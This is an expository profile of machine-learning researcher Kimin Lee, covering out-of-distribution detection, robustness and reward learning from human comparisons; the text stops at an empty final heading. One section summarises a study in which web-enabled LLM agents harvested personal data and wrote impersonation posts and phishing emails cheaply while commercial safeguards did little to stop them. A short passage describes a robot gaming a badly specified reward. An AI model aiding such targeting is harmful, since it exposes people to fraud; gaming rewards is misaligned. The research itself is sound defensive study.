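# Kimin Lee's research on out-of-distribution detection and learning from human preferences

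## Who Kimin Lee is and what he has said about AI risk

Kimin Lee (이기민) is a machine learning researcher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in South Korea. He studies how a trained model can detect that an input is unlike its training data, and how a system can learn what people want from a small number of human judgements. He spent much of his doctorate on the first problem, and the second recurs throughout his later work on simulated robots, image generators and software agents. A bibliography titled *Kimin Lee* lists at least 90 papers between 2016 and October 2025, most with several co-authors.

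Lee finished his PhD at KAIST in 2020 under Jinwoo Shin, who runs ALIN Lab. According to the alumni list in ALIN Lab's *Members*, he then held a postdoctoral fellowship at UC Berkeley with the robot-learning researcher Pieter Abbeel, worked at Google Research, and returned to KAIST as an assistant professor. KAIST's *Researcher Page* also lists him as an assistant professor, in the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI. Both pages are undated, so he may have been promoted since. Lee runs his own group, which Jian Kim, a student intern there, lists as Rise Lab. He also still shares students with Shin. Junsu Kim, a doctoral student at ALIN Lab, names the two as joint advisers.

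### From wireless networks to human feedback

The earliest entries on the *Kimin Lee* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, are two 2016 papers outside core machine learning, one on managing interference in wireless networks and one on predicting people's movements. Seungwon Shin, a KAIST electrical engineer, co-authored the first and worked with Lee again years later on research into the misuse of language models. By 2017 Lee was publishing on neural networks, particularly on classifiers and how far to trust them.

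A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given an image, it computes one score per class, z₁ to z_K, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives an image the scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.67.

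That number is a poor guide to whether the image belongs to any of the three classes. The probabilities add up to one whatever the input, so a photograph of a teapot also gets probabilities for cat, dog and horse, and one of them may be very high. Softmax also keeps only the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, although scores that low might have indicated that the image fitted none of the classes. The teapot is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one drawn from a different source than the training data. Lee's 2018 detector for such inputs instead uses Mahalanobis distance, the distance from a point to the centre of a cluster, measured in units of the cluster's spread in each direction.

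In 2019 he wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika on whether training a model on other data first makes it more robust and improves its uncertainty estimates. Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety.

Towards the end of the doctorate Lee moved to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot, and picks an action, such as a force to apply at each joint. It then receives a reward, which is just a number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Training changes the policy so as to make the expected value of

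r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the designer wants from the agent has to get into those rewards somehow, because the training procedure optimizes nothing else.

His first papers in the field dealt with a problem related to the OOD problem, that agents often do well where they trained and badly elsewhere. His 2020 papers proposed two remedies, network randomization and training agents on augmented data, meaning altered copies of what they observe. He published a lot during and after his years at Berkeley, on rather scattered topics. Decision Transformer (2021) recast reinforcement learning as sequence modelling, and URLB, from the same year, is a benchmark for agents that learn without a task reward. His 2022 work covered pretraining on videos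 that contain no record of actions, masked world models for controlling robots from camera images, and InstructRL, which builds instruction-following agents on models pretrained on images and text. In 2023 he worked on controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD), which lets agents find skills without supervision, and Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP), which guides an agent with multimodal rewards, meaning rewards computed from more than one kind of data.

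In a video game, the reward can be the score. For most tasks, someone has to write a formula for the reward, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to clear crumbs off a table and rewards it for every camera frame in which no crumbs are visible. The robot can earn full reward by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor or by turning the camera to the wall. The engineer can add a penalty for each of these behaviors, but only after thinking of it.

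The same engineer could easily tell which of two short clips showed the robot doing the job better, and preference-based reinforcement learning makes use of this. A person compares pairs of clips, called segments. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people preferred, and the agent trains on those scores instead of a formula. Human time is the bottleneck, because an agent may take millions of steps in training and nobody is going to judge millions of clips. A method's success therefore depends on its feedback efficiency, which is how well the agent performs for a given number of human labels. PEBBLE, which Lee published in 2021 with Laura Smith and Abbeel, was an attempt to improve feedback efficiency. A reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons is still only a guess at what people want, and an agent can exploit a bad guess much as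 it can exploit a bad formula.

In 2023 Lee and his co-authors applied the approach to systems that generate images from text. Since 2024 he has published a good deal on safety and security. This work includes a defence against malicious image editing, a data-poisoning attack on image generators, a study of attacks through very long prompts, a safety test for agents that operate mobile phones, and a paper on how training a model for agent tasks can accidentally make it less safe.

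### What he has put his name to

In 2023 Lee signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show worried experts how many others shared their concern. It lists Lee among the AI scientists, as a research scientist at Google Research. Other signatories include Jinwoo Shin, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

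Signing a one-sentence statement is limited evidence of what someone thinks. It does commit the signer to a claim that many researchers would refuse to endorse, that extinction from AI is a serious enough possibility to deserve attention on the scale of nuclear war. But it doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, when or how they think it might happen, or what they think governments or companies should do about it.

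The other document is *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 research paper with 33 authors, including Lee, Shin, Mazeika and Bengio. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they adapt human tests for ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human cognition based on a century of ability testing. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100%.

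GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the unevenness of the scores across abilities now matters more than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the obvious dispute over how much a zero in one ability should lower the total score. They concede that equal weights are one choice among many. They think a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they advise evaluators to report the whole profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes how the total is calculated, on the ground that general intelligence in people means adequacy across all the main abilities, and that an extreme deficit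 in one usually disables the person. It compares models under a range of exponents for combining the scores. Adding up GPT-5's ten scores gives 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a milder criticism. It counts in the underlying theory's favour that psychologists developed it without intending to judge AI, but argues that the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the rule for certifying a system as AGI are later decisions that need disclosure.

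None of this is a position on how dangerous AI is. The paper distinguishes AGI from other strategically important kinds of AI, such as systems able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid. It notes that these could arrive before or after AGI, so a low score does not mean a system is safe.

Lee has recorded few views on AI risk, mainly in these two documents. Both are collective texts, and neither is a basis for attributing to him a probability of catastrophe, a timeline or a preferred policy.

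### The study of web-enabled language models

Lee's research on misuse concerns much more immediate harms. He and Seungwon Shin led a KAIST team that studied large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, when they can also use web tools. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) examined how much such a system would help someone attack people through their personal data, and at what cost. The first author, Hanna Kim, was a doctoral student at the time. Kim and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024, and it appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, in August 2025.

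They tested three kinds of abuse: collecting personal information, writing posts that impersonate somebody, and writing phishing emails aimed at a particular person. The agents collected personal information with a precision (the share of collected items that were correct) of up to 95.9%, which doesn't measure how much true information they missed. Of the impersonation posts, 93.9% passed as authentic.

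The phishing result is harder to pin down because two accounts of it differ. Kim and colleagues report in the abstract that the agents raised the click rate on phishing links "by 46.67%", but in KAIST's announcement of the study, *EE Prof. Seungwon Shin’s Team Validates Cyber Risks of LLMs*, the probability of a click rose "to 46.67%". If 20% of people had clicked on an ordinary phishing email, a rise "by" 46.67% would bring the rate to about 29% as a relative increase or about 67% as percentage points, compared with 46.67% in KAIST's version. On any reading the emails worked on a worrying share of participants, but anyone quoting the number should say which of the three it is.

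The low cost may be the more important result. According to KAIST, an action such as stealing personal information takes 5 to 20 seconds on average and costs 30 to 60 won, or roughly 2 to 4 US cents. Tailoring a deception to one person used to take enough effort to limit how many people were worth deceiving. At a few cents each, that limit mostly disappears. The team also found that the safeguards in commercial models did little to stop this, though both the models and their safeguards have changed since 2024.

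Press coverage followed in South Korea, and some of it spelled his name differently. Asia Business Daily's *KAIST "Chat GPT and Others Prove Possibility of 'Personal Information Misuse'"* spells it "Lee Gimin". Both the newspaper and the university quoted Hanna Kim and Seungwon Shin, but not Lee. Kim said that the threat grows exponentially as LLMs gain capabilities. The headline figures do not establish that, since they measure success in three scenarios, not a rate of growth. They do support her more modest point that security measures must account for what a model can do once it has tools.

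## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier that was never trained on teapots may confidently call one a cat. Its designers can either train the network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs or leave it unchanged and compute a better warning signal from it. Lee worked on the first approach in 2017 and the second in 2018. His later work also addresses misplaced confidence, using disagreement among reward models and confidence-aware rewards for image generators.

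### Training a classifier to be unsure

Lee first encountered this problem in ensembles, groups of networks that pool their predictions. In an older method called multiple choice learning, only the network that handles a training image best learns from it, so the networks become specialists. In *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017), Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained five small networks this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks. One network recognized 99.9% of the birds and nothing else. The specialists also made confident predictions outside their specialties, so averaging the five sets of probabilities often produced a wrong answer.

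Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss. The best network for an image still learns the correct label, while the others learn to give every class the same probability, 10% each in this case. Using five larger networks that shared some features, the method reduced the error rate by 14.05% relative to an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10 and by 6.60% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 alone also made low-confidence predictions on house numbers.

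That side effect became the goal of the next paper. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a single classifier to minimize

E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P(y|x))]

The first term is the usual loss, an average over training images that falls as the classifier puts more probability on the correct label. The second term is the average over OOD inputs of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities P are from the uniform distribution U. β sets the weight of the second term.

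No training set can cover every input a classifier might meet, so it matters which OOD examples are used in training. In a two-dimensional test, Lee and his co-authors scattered 100 OOD points over a square 100 units wide, and the classifier stayed overconfident near the training data. When they drew the 100 points from a square 40 units wide, closer to the data, the classifier's confidence was low everywhere outside the labelled regions. They concluded that the most useful OOD examples lie just outside the training data.

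In an ordinary generative adversarial network, a generator turns random numbers into images, a discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Lee and his co-authors gave the generator a second objective, to produce images on which the classifier's probabilities are close to uniform. The first objective favours images that resemble the training data and the second favours images on which the classifier has low confidence, so the generated images should end up near the boundary of the training data. The classifier and the generator train in alternation, each using the other's latest version.

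The usual test sets a threshold that 95% of ordinary test images pass, then measures the share of OOD images that the detector rejects, here called the detection rate. Using house numbers as the OOD training data for a CIFAR-10 classifier raised the detection rate for house numbers from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the rate for LSUN, a set of photographed scenes, fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. Training with the generator instead raised the LSUN rate to 39.1%. For a classifier of house numbers, an easier case, the rate rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. The version with the generator trains only on in-distribution images, as Lee and colleagues stress, but they chose settings such as β using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset.

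Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar-looking images also makes it uncertain about some that it could have labelled correctly. Outlier exposure, a later method, uses real images in place of generated ones and a loss that differs from Lee's only by a constant. Li, Lu and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). It improved detection on most of their benchmarks, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes with changes such as added noise.

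### The Mahalanobis score

The 2018 detector needs no retraining. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a finished classifier and look at its features, the list of numbers f(x) that its last hidden layer computes for an input x. They average the features of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. They then compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their own class mean, pooled over all the classes. The score of a new input is

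M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A very negative score marks the input as unusual.

Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, with means (0,0) and (6,0), and that Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25. Within each class, the standard deviation is then 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The points (2,0) and (0,2) are both 2 units from the first mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is therefore typical of the class, while the second is four standard deviations from the mean.

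A classifier built on the same two Gaussian distributions would not detect this. Its probability for the first class depends only on the difference between the squared distances to the two means. The squared distances are 16 and 25 at (0,2), and 0 and 9 at (0,0). The difference is 9 in both cases, so the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−4.5)), or 98.9%, at both points. Confidence is lower, about 82%, at the ordinary point (2,0), which is a little closer to the other class's mean.

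The theoretical case for the method relies on the same cancellation. If every class is Gaussian and all share one covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form, because the part of the distance common to all classes drops out. Lee and his co-authors infer that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian in this way. The algebra doesn't establish this, since many non-Gaussian distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. Their experimental support is better. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the original softmax classifier.

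Two additions improve the score. The first changes each pixel of the input slightly in the direction that raises M(x), by computing x + ε·sign(∇M(x)), and scores the altered image. In the experiments, this separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. The second computes a score M_ℓ at each of several network layers ℓ, using that layer's means and covariance, and adds the scores with weights α_ℓ.

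When a CIFAR-10 classifier was given images of house numbers, softmax confidence had a detection rate of 32.5%. ODIN, the strongest earlier method, reached 86.6% by combining input perturbation with a rescaled softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis score alone reached only 54.5%. Adding input perturbation raised it to 92.3%, and adding layer weights as well raised it to 96.4%.

They also need tuning, and this is the weakest point of the 2018 results. In the main experiments, Lee and his co-authors fitted the weights and chose ε using 1,000 images from each pair of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so the detector was tuned on samples of what it was supposed to detect. They then repeated the experiments, tuning on adversarial examples instead of OOD images. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and anyone with the training data can make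 them. The table gives detection rates, in percent, for four of the 18 pairings under both kinds of tuning. ResNet and DenseNet are the two network designs, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes.

| Network and training data | OOD data | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on adversarial | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
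| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 40.3 | 75.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 91.9 | 12.2 | 41.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 90.9 | 31.6 | 56.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 16.7 | 41.2 | 91.4 | 42.1 | 91.4 |

Lee and colleagues say that their method keeps its performance without OOD data and beats ODIN even when ODIN has that data. The first claim holds for some pairings, such as the one in the last row, but clearly not for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The second holds for 15 of the 18 detection rates, and the three exceptions all use house numbers as the OOD data. Later researchers often avoid the issue by dropping the layer weights. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) does so explicitly, citing evidence that tuning on one OOD set biases a detector towards that set.

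### Attacks, noisy labels and new classes

The paper also covers the detection of adversarial attacks. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen abnormal input as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Lee and his co-authors consider arguably the most effective of the four they tried, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector. (The introduction gives the 95.8% as a detection rate, but the results table shows it is an AUROC.) A detector tuned only on the simplest attack still reached 93.9%.

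All four attacks targeted only the classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, looks for a small change to the image that makes the classifier wrong, and its objective does not include the Mahalanobis score. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a term that keeps the score high. This was already a reasonable worry in 2018. As their source for the attack, Lee and his co-authors cite Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 study of how to bypass ten detection methods. High detection figures against attackers unaware of the detector are therefore weak evidence of security.

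The fitted Gaussians also helped with mislabeled training data. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) puts a similar classifier on the fixed features of a network whose training labels were partly wrong. This classifier was significantly more robust to the wrong labels than softmax and lost little accuracy when the labels were clean.

The method in the 2018 paper can also add new classes to a trained classifier by computing a mean for each one and updating the covariance. This avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones, because the network itself doesn't change. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) address forgetting in a network that keeps training. They train it on unlabeled images from outside the task, selected partly by the model's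 confidence, using a loss that preserves earlier knowledge and a step to limit overfitting to the newest classes. They report up to 15.8% higher accuracy and 46.5% less forgetting than the best earlier method.

### Criticism and repairs

The Mahalanobis score is good at spotting house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles, but it does much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it with CIFAR-10, which has different classes but the same kind of picture. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for plain softmax confidence.

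To find out why, they split the squared distance into a sum over directions in feature space. The CIFAR-10 images lay further out in the 120 directions where the training features varied most. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which contributed so much to the total that they obscured the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class, which largely cancels the contribution of the uninformative directions. It raised the AUROC to 81.0%, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a benchmark of genetic sequences. With fine-tuned versions of large pre-trained networks, most of the advantage disappeared, except on the genetic data.

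The subtraction can also remove the signal that an input is anomalous. In the two-feature example above, the single Gaussian has mean (3,0) and variances 13 and 0.25. The relative distance is about −0.69 at both the typical point (0,0) and the anomaly (0,2), because the two classes don't differ vertically and the vertical part cancels. The relative version relies on unfamiliar inputs differing from the training data in the same directions in which the known classes differ from each other, which is plausible for a new kind of animal but less so for images from a broken camera.

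Lee himself had worked on another approach to near misses. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) describes a method that places each input in a tree of categories instead of labeling it "known" or "unknown". The ideal output for a dog whose breed was not in the training data is "some new kind of dog".

A second problem became obvious only with larger and more varied networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared two strong image classifiers and found that the score missed 58.2% of OOD images with the first and 31.3% with the second, although the first was the more accurate classifier. They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, these lengths would be nearly constant within a class. In the first network, they varied widely both within and between classes. Inputs with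 short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they resembled the training data, so the detector accepted them. Plain black images can produce short vectors, which helps explain why the method sometimes failed on inputs that should be easy to detect.

The fix is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing anything else. Across 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this reduced the average share of OOD images mistaken for in-distribution ones from 42.5% to 34.9%. The average was 52.7% for softmax confidence and 41.9% for ViM, the best method outside the Mahalanobis family. For one network, the share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Normalization made results slightly worse for three networks, but in two of those the feature lengths had not been a problem to begin with.

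In 2025, the original score in its simple form, with one layer and no perturbation, was still close to the best rivals on average but unreliable from one network to the next. The normalized version beat them all but still missed about a third of the OOD images. Eight years after the original, researchers are still modifying the formula more than replacing it. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found the original weak on inputs close to the training classes, and improved it by adjusting the covariance. *MahaVar* (2026) starts from the normalized version and adds information from the distances to all the classes, whereas Lee's score uses only the distance to the nearest. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes both the original and the normalized score among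 the methods it compares.

Li and colleagues think this whole approach is mistaken. A detector of this kind measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. An input from a different distribution can still have similar features, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Softmax confidence is also unreliable, since it can be low for an ordinary photograph with two objects in it.

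They also measured how much a better formula could help. For each network they trained a simple classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do, and treated its error as the lowest that methods using those features could reach. On difficult data this minimum was well above zero. Keeping only the most informative directions closed much of the gap between the minimum and the Mahalanobis score's error, but these directions differed from one OOD dataset to the next, so nobody could choose them in advance. Detection also improved when they deliberately made the Gaussian model fit the training features worse, by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix. This casts some doubt on the idea that the score works because it measures probability density well.

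No formula can recover a distinction that the features do not contain. How much this matters in practice depends on the network. Three classes give a network very little to learn from. For the largest network Li and his co-authors tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the floor on a hard benchmark was a little over 5%. They accept that extensive pre-training generally helps. Their argument rules out a guarantee that a detector will catch every strange input, which should worry anyone who relies on one to do so, but it doesn't show that a detector that catches two thirds of them is useless.

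### What pre-training adds

In 2019, Lee helped show that pre-training improves out-of-distribution detection. Kaiming He and colleagues had reported in 2018 that networks trained from scratch for long enough matched pre-trained ones on standard tasks, which suggested that pre-training only saved time. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accepted this for accuracy on clean data, but tested whether pre-training improved robustness and uncertainty estimates. They trained networks on downsampled ImageNet images, fine-tuned them briefly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and compared them with networks trained from scratch.

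Pre-training brought large gains on most measures. With plain softmax confidence, it raised the AUROC for detecting OOD images from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100, but only from 91.5% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10. Calibration error, the typical gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100. With wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 training data, the error averaged over all levels of corruption fell from 28.7% to 15.9%. Longer training could not achieve this, because the network eventually memorizes the wrong labels. When some classes had far fewer examples than others, pre-training also beat methods designed for that problem.

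Most of the benefit remained when Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated several of the tests. This suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from ImageNet containing many of the same animals and vehicles.

The main result was greater robustness to adversarial examples. Adversarial training, the standard defence, generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Doing this during pre-training as well raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, and barely changed accuracy on clean images. Each attack used 20 steps to search for a harmful change and could alter each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

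Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible one. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks run together, which lowered one published defence's accuracy from a reported 47.6% to 9.9% and another's by only about one point. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that AutoAttack found lower accuracy than almost all the original evaluations had. The 57.4% is therefore best read as an upper limit. The gain of 11.6 points is more reliable than the 57.4% itself, because both networks faced the same attack and both relied on adversarial training, which had survived earlier rounds of attack when most other defences had not.

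## Learning a reward from few human comparisons

Several of Lee's papers from 2021 to 2023 are about training useful behaviour from a small number of human comparisons. A person comparing two clips says only which one is better, but a robot in training needs a reward at every step.

### From comparisons to rewards

The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons. The reward model gives each step of a segment a reward, and R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two segments of equal length. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is

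P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, this is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

L = −[y₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + y₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

The label (y₁, y₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose segment 1, (0, 1) if they chose segment 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person agrees with the prediction and 1.31 if they disagree. Either way, the update raises the chosen segment's total relative to the other's.

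The formula is a softmax over two totals, so adding 5 to the reward of every step would not change its predictions. Many different reward functions therefore fit the same answers, and Lee's implementations keep the output of each reward network between −1 and 1.

Lee's work started from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues combined this model with deep reinforcement learning. Their agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their experience. The team used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard that data, because they cope better with a reward that changes during training. But these algorithms need a lot of new experience, which means a lot of work for the human teacher.

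### PEBBLE

The two main changes in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) are that the agent explores before anyone labels anything and that it keeps learning from all its past experience.

An untrained robot twitches at random, and a person who compares two clips of twitching can't convey much. PEBBLE therefore starts with a phase that has no task reward, in which the agent tries to maximize the entropy of the states it visits, −E[log p(s)]. The distribution p is unknown, so the algorithm uses distances between states instead. The reward for reaching state s_t is

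r_int(s_t) = log ‖s_t − s_tᵏ‖

where s_tᵏ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. A state far from anything seen before earns a high reward, so the agent spreads out. In the experiments this phase lasted 10,000 steps.

The algorithm then picks pairs of segments from the stored experience and asks the teacher to compare them. It can pick pairs at random, pairs on which three separately initialized reward models disagree, or pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50%. It trains the reward models on the answers, then uses the updated models to recompute the reward of every stored step. The agent continues training with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse experience from earlier policies. The next round of questions begins after a fixed number of steps.

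Recomputing the stored rewards, or relabeling, matters because SAC learns from them. SAC estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and for each stored step it moves this estimate towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose an early reward model gave a robot 0.8 for throwing itself forward, and later comparisons lowered this to 0.1. Without relabeling, SAC would train on old records of the lunge with a reward of 0.8 alongside new ones with 0.1, and the old records would keep raising its estimate. Relabeling changes the old rewards to 0.1 without any new experience or human answers.

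Most tests used a simulated teacher, a program that answers each query according to the task's true reward, which the agent never sees. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and his co-authors also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. This version performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even though some runs had 2,100 comparisons.

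PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robotic manipulation tasks, but these tasks needed far more labels. The budgets ran from 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons on four of them, and from 25,000 to 50,000 on opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. Even at 1,000 comparisons an hour, 50,000 would take a person 50 hours.

They tested what the method's parts contributed by removing them and training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Relabeling improved performance substantially, and the exploration phase improved it further. Choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing at random on this task but made no difference on the two easier locomotion tasks. Comparing longer segments worked better than comparing single steps, probably because longer segments give more context.

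The researchers also acted as the teachers, comparing one-second clips for an hour at most. Fifty comparisons each were enough to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole and a one-legged hopper to do a backflip, and 200 taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Another 200 corrected a flaw in a standard benchmark, where a two-legged walker could earn top scores from the hand-written reward while moving on only one leg. After training on the comparisons, it used both. People can evidently correct a fault visible in a short clip. But these teachers had designed the algorithm, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work with anyone else.

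### Teachers who make mistakes

A simulated teacher that always answers correctly makes experiments quick and easy to score, but it is a poor model of a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around less reliable ones. The general teacher prefers segment i to segment j with probability

P(i ≻ j) = exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r_tⁱ) / (exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r_tⁱ) + exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r_tʲ))

where r_t is the true reward at step t and H is the length of the segment. A very large β makes the teacher always choose the segment with the higher total, and β = 0 makes the choice a coin flip. The noisy teacher has β = 1, so it is least reliable on close calls. If two totals differ by only 0.1, it picks the better segment 52.5% of the time.

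The short-sighted teacher has γ below 1, which gives earlier steps less weight. If one two-step segment has rewards (3, 0) and another has (0, 2), the first wins by 3 to 2 when the rewards are added without discounting. With γ at 0.5, the earlier step counts for half, so the first segment loses by 1.5 to 2. B-Pref uses a milder 0.9, but over a 50-step segment that still puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps.

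The mistaken teacher reverses its answer 10% of the time. The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither segment is good enough, and the indifferent teacher calls a tie if the two totals are close. The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves. Each teacher has only one of these faults. This makes the effect of each fault easy to isolate, but it leaves out people with more than one, such as those who are both hasty and inconsistent.

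Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their PPO version of the 2017 method with all these teachers on two locomotion and two manipulation tasks. PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially on manipulation. Both methods had the exploration phase and chose queries by disagreement, so PEBBLE's advantage probably came from off-policy learning with relabeling. Both often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the model on slightly less certain labels, helped only marginally.

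Letting teachers skip a query or call a tie did no such damage. On the four-legged robot, teachers with these options were more useful than one who always chose one of the two clips. Forcing a choice between nearly identical clips adds little information, so an interface for human teachers should probably include a "neither" button.

Later researchers worked on handling wrong preference labels. *RIME* (2024) keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase but adds a warm start before the first queries and a reward-learning step designed for such labels.

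In the B-Pref experiments with the four-legged robot, choosing uncertain pairs worked best, even though the teacher called more of them ties. But a query can be informative about the reward and still be useless to the agent. For example, a robot may already be able to stand when the most uncertain pair shows two ways of rolling on the floor, left over from the exploration phase. The teacher's answer then improves the reward model for behavior the policy no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this mismatch is a neglected cause of poor feedback efficiency. They align the queries with the current policy and change how the agent replays its experience, and report needing substantially fewer human labels and less agent experience.

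### Getting more from each label

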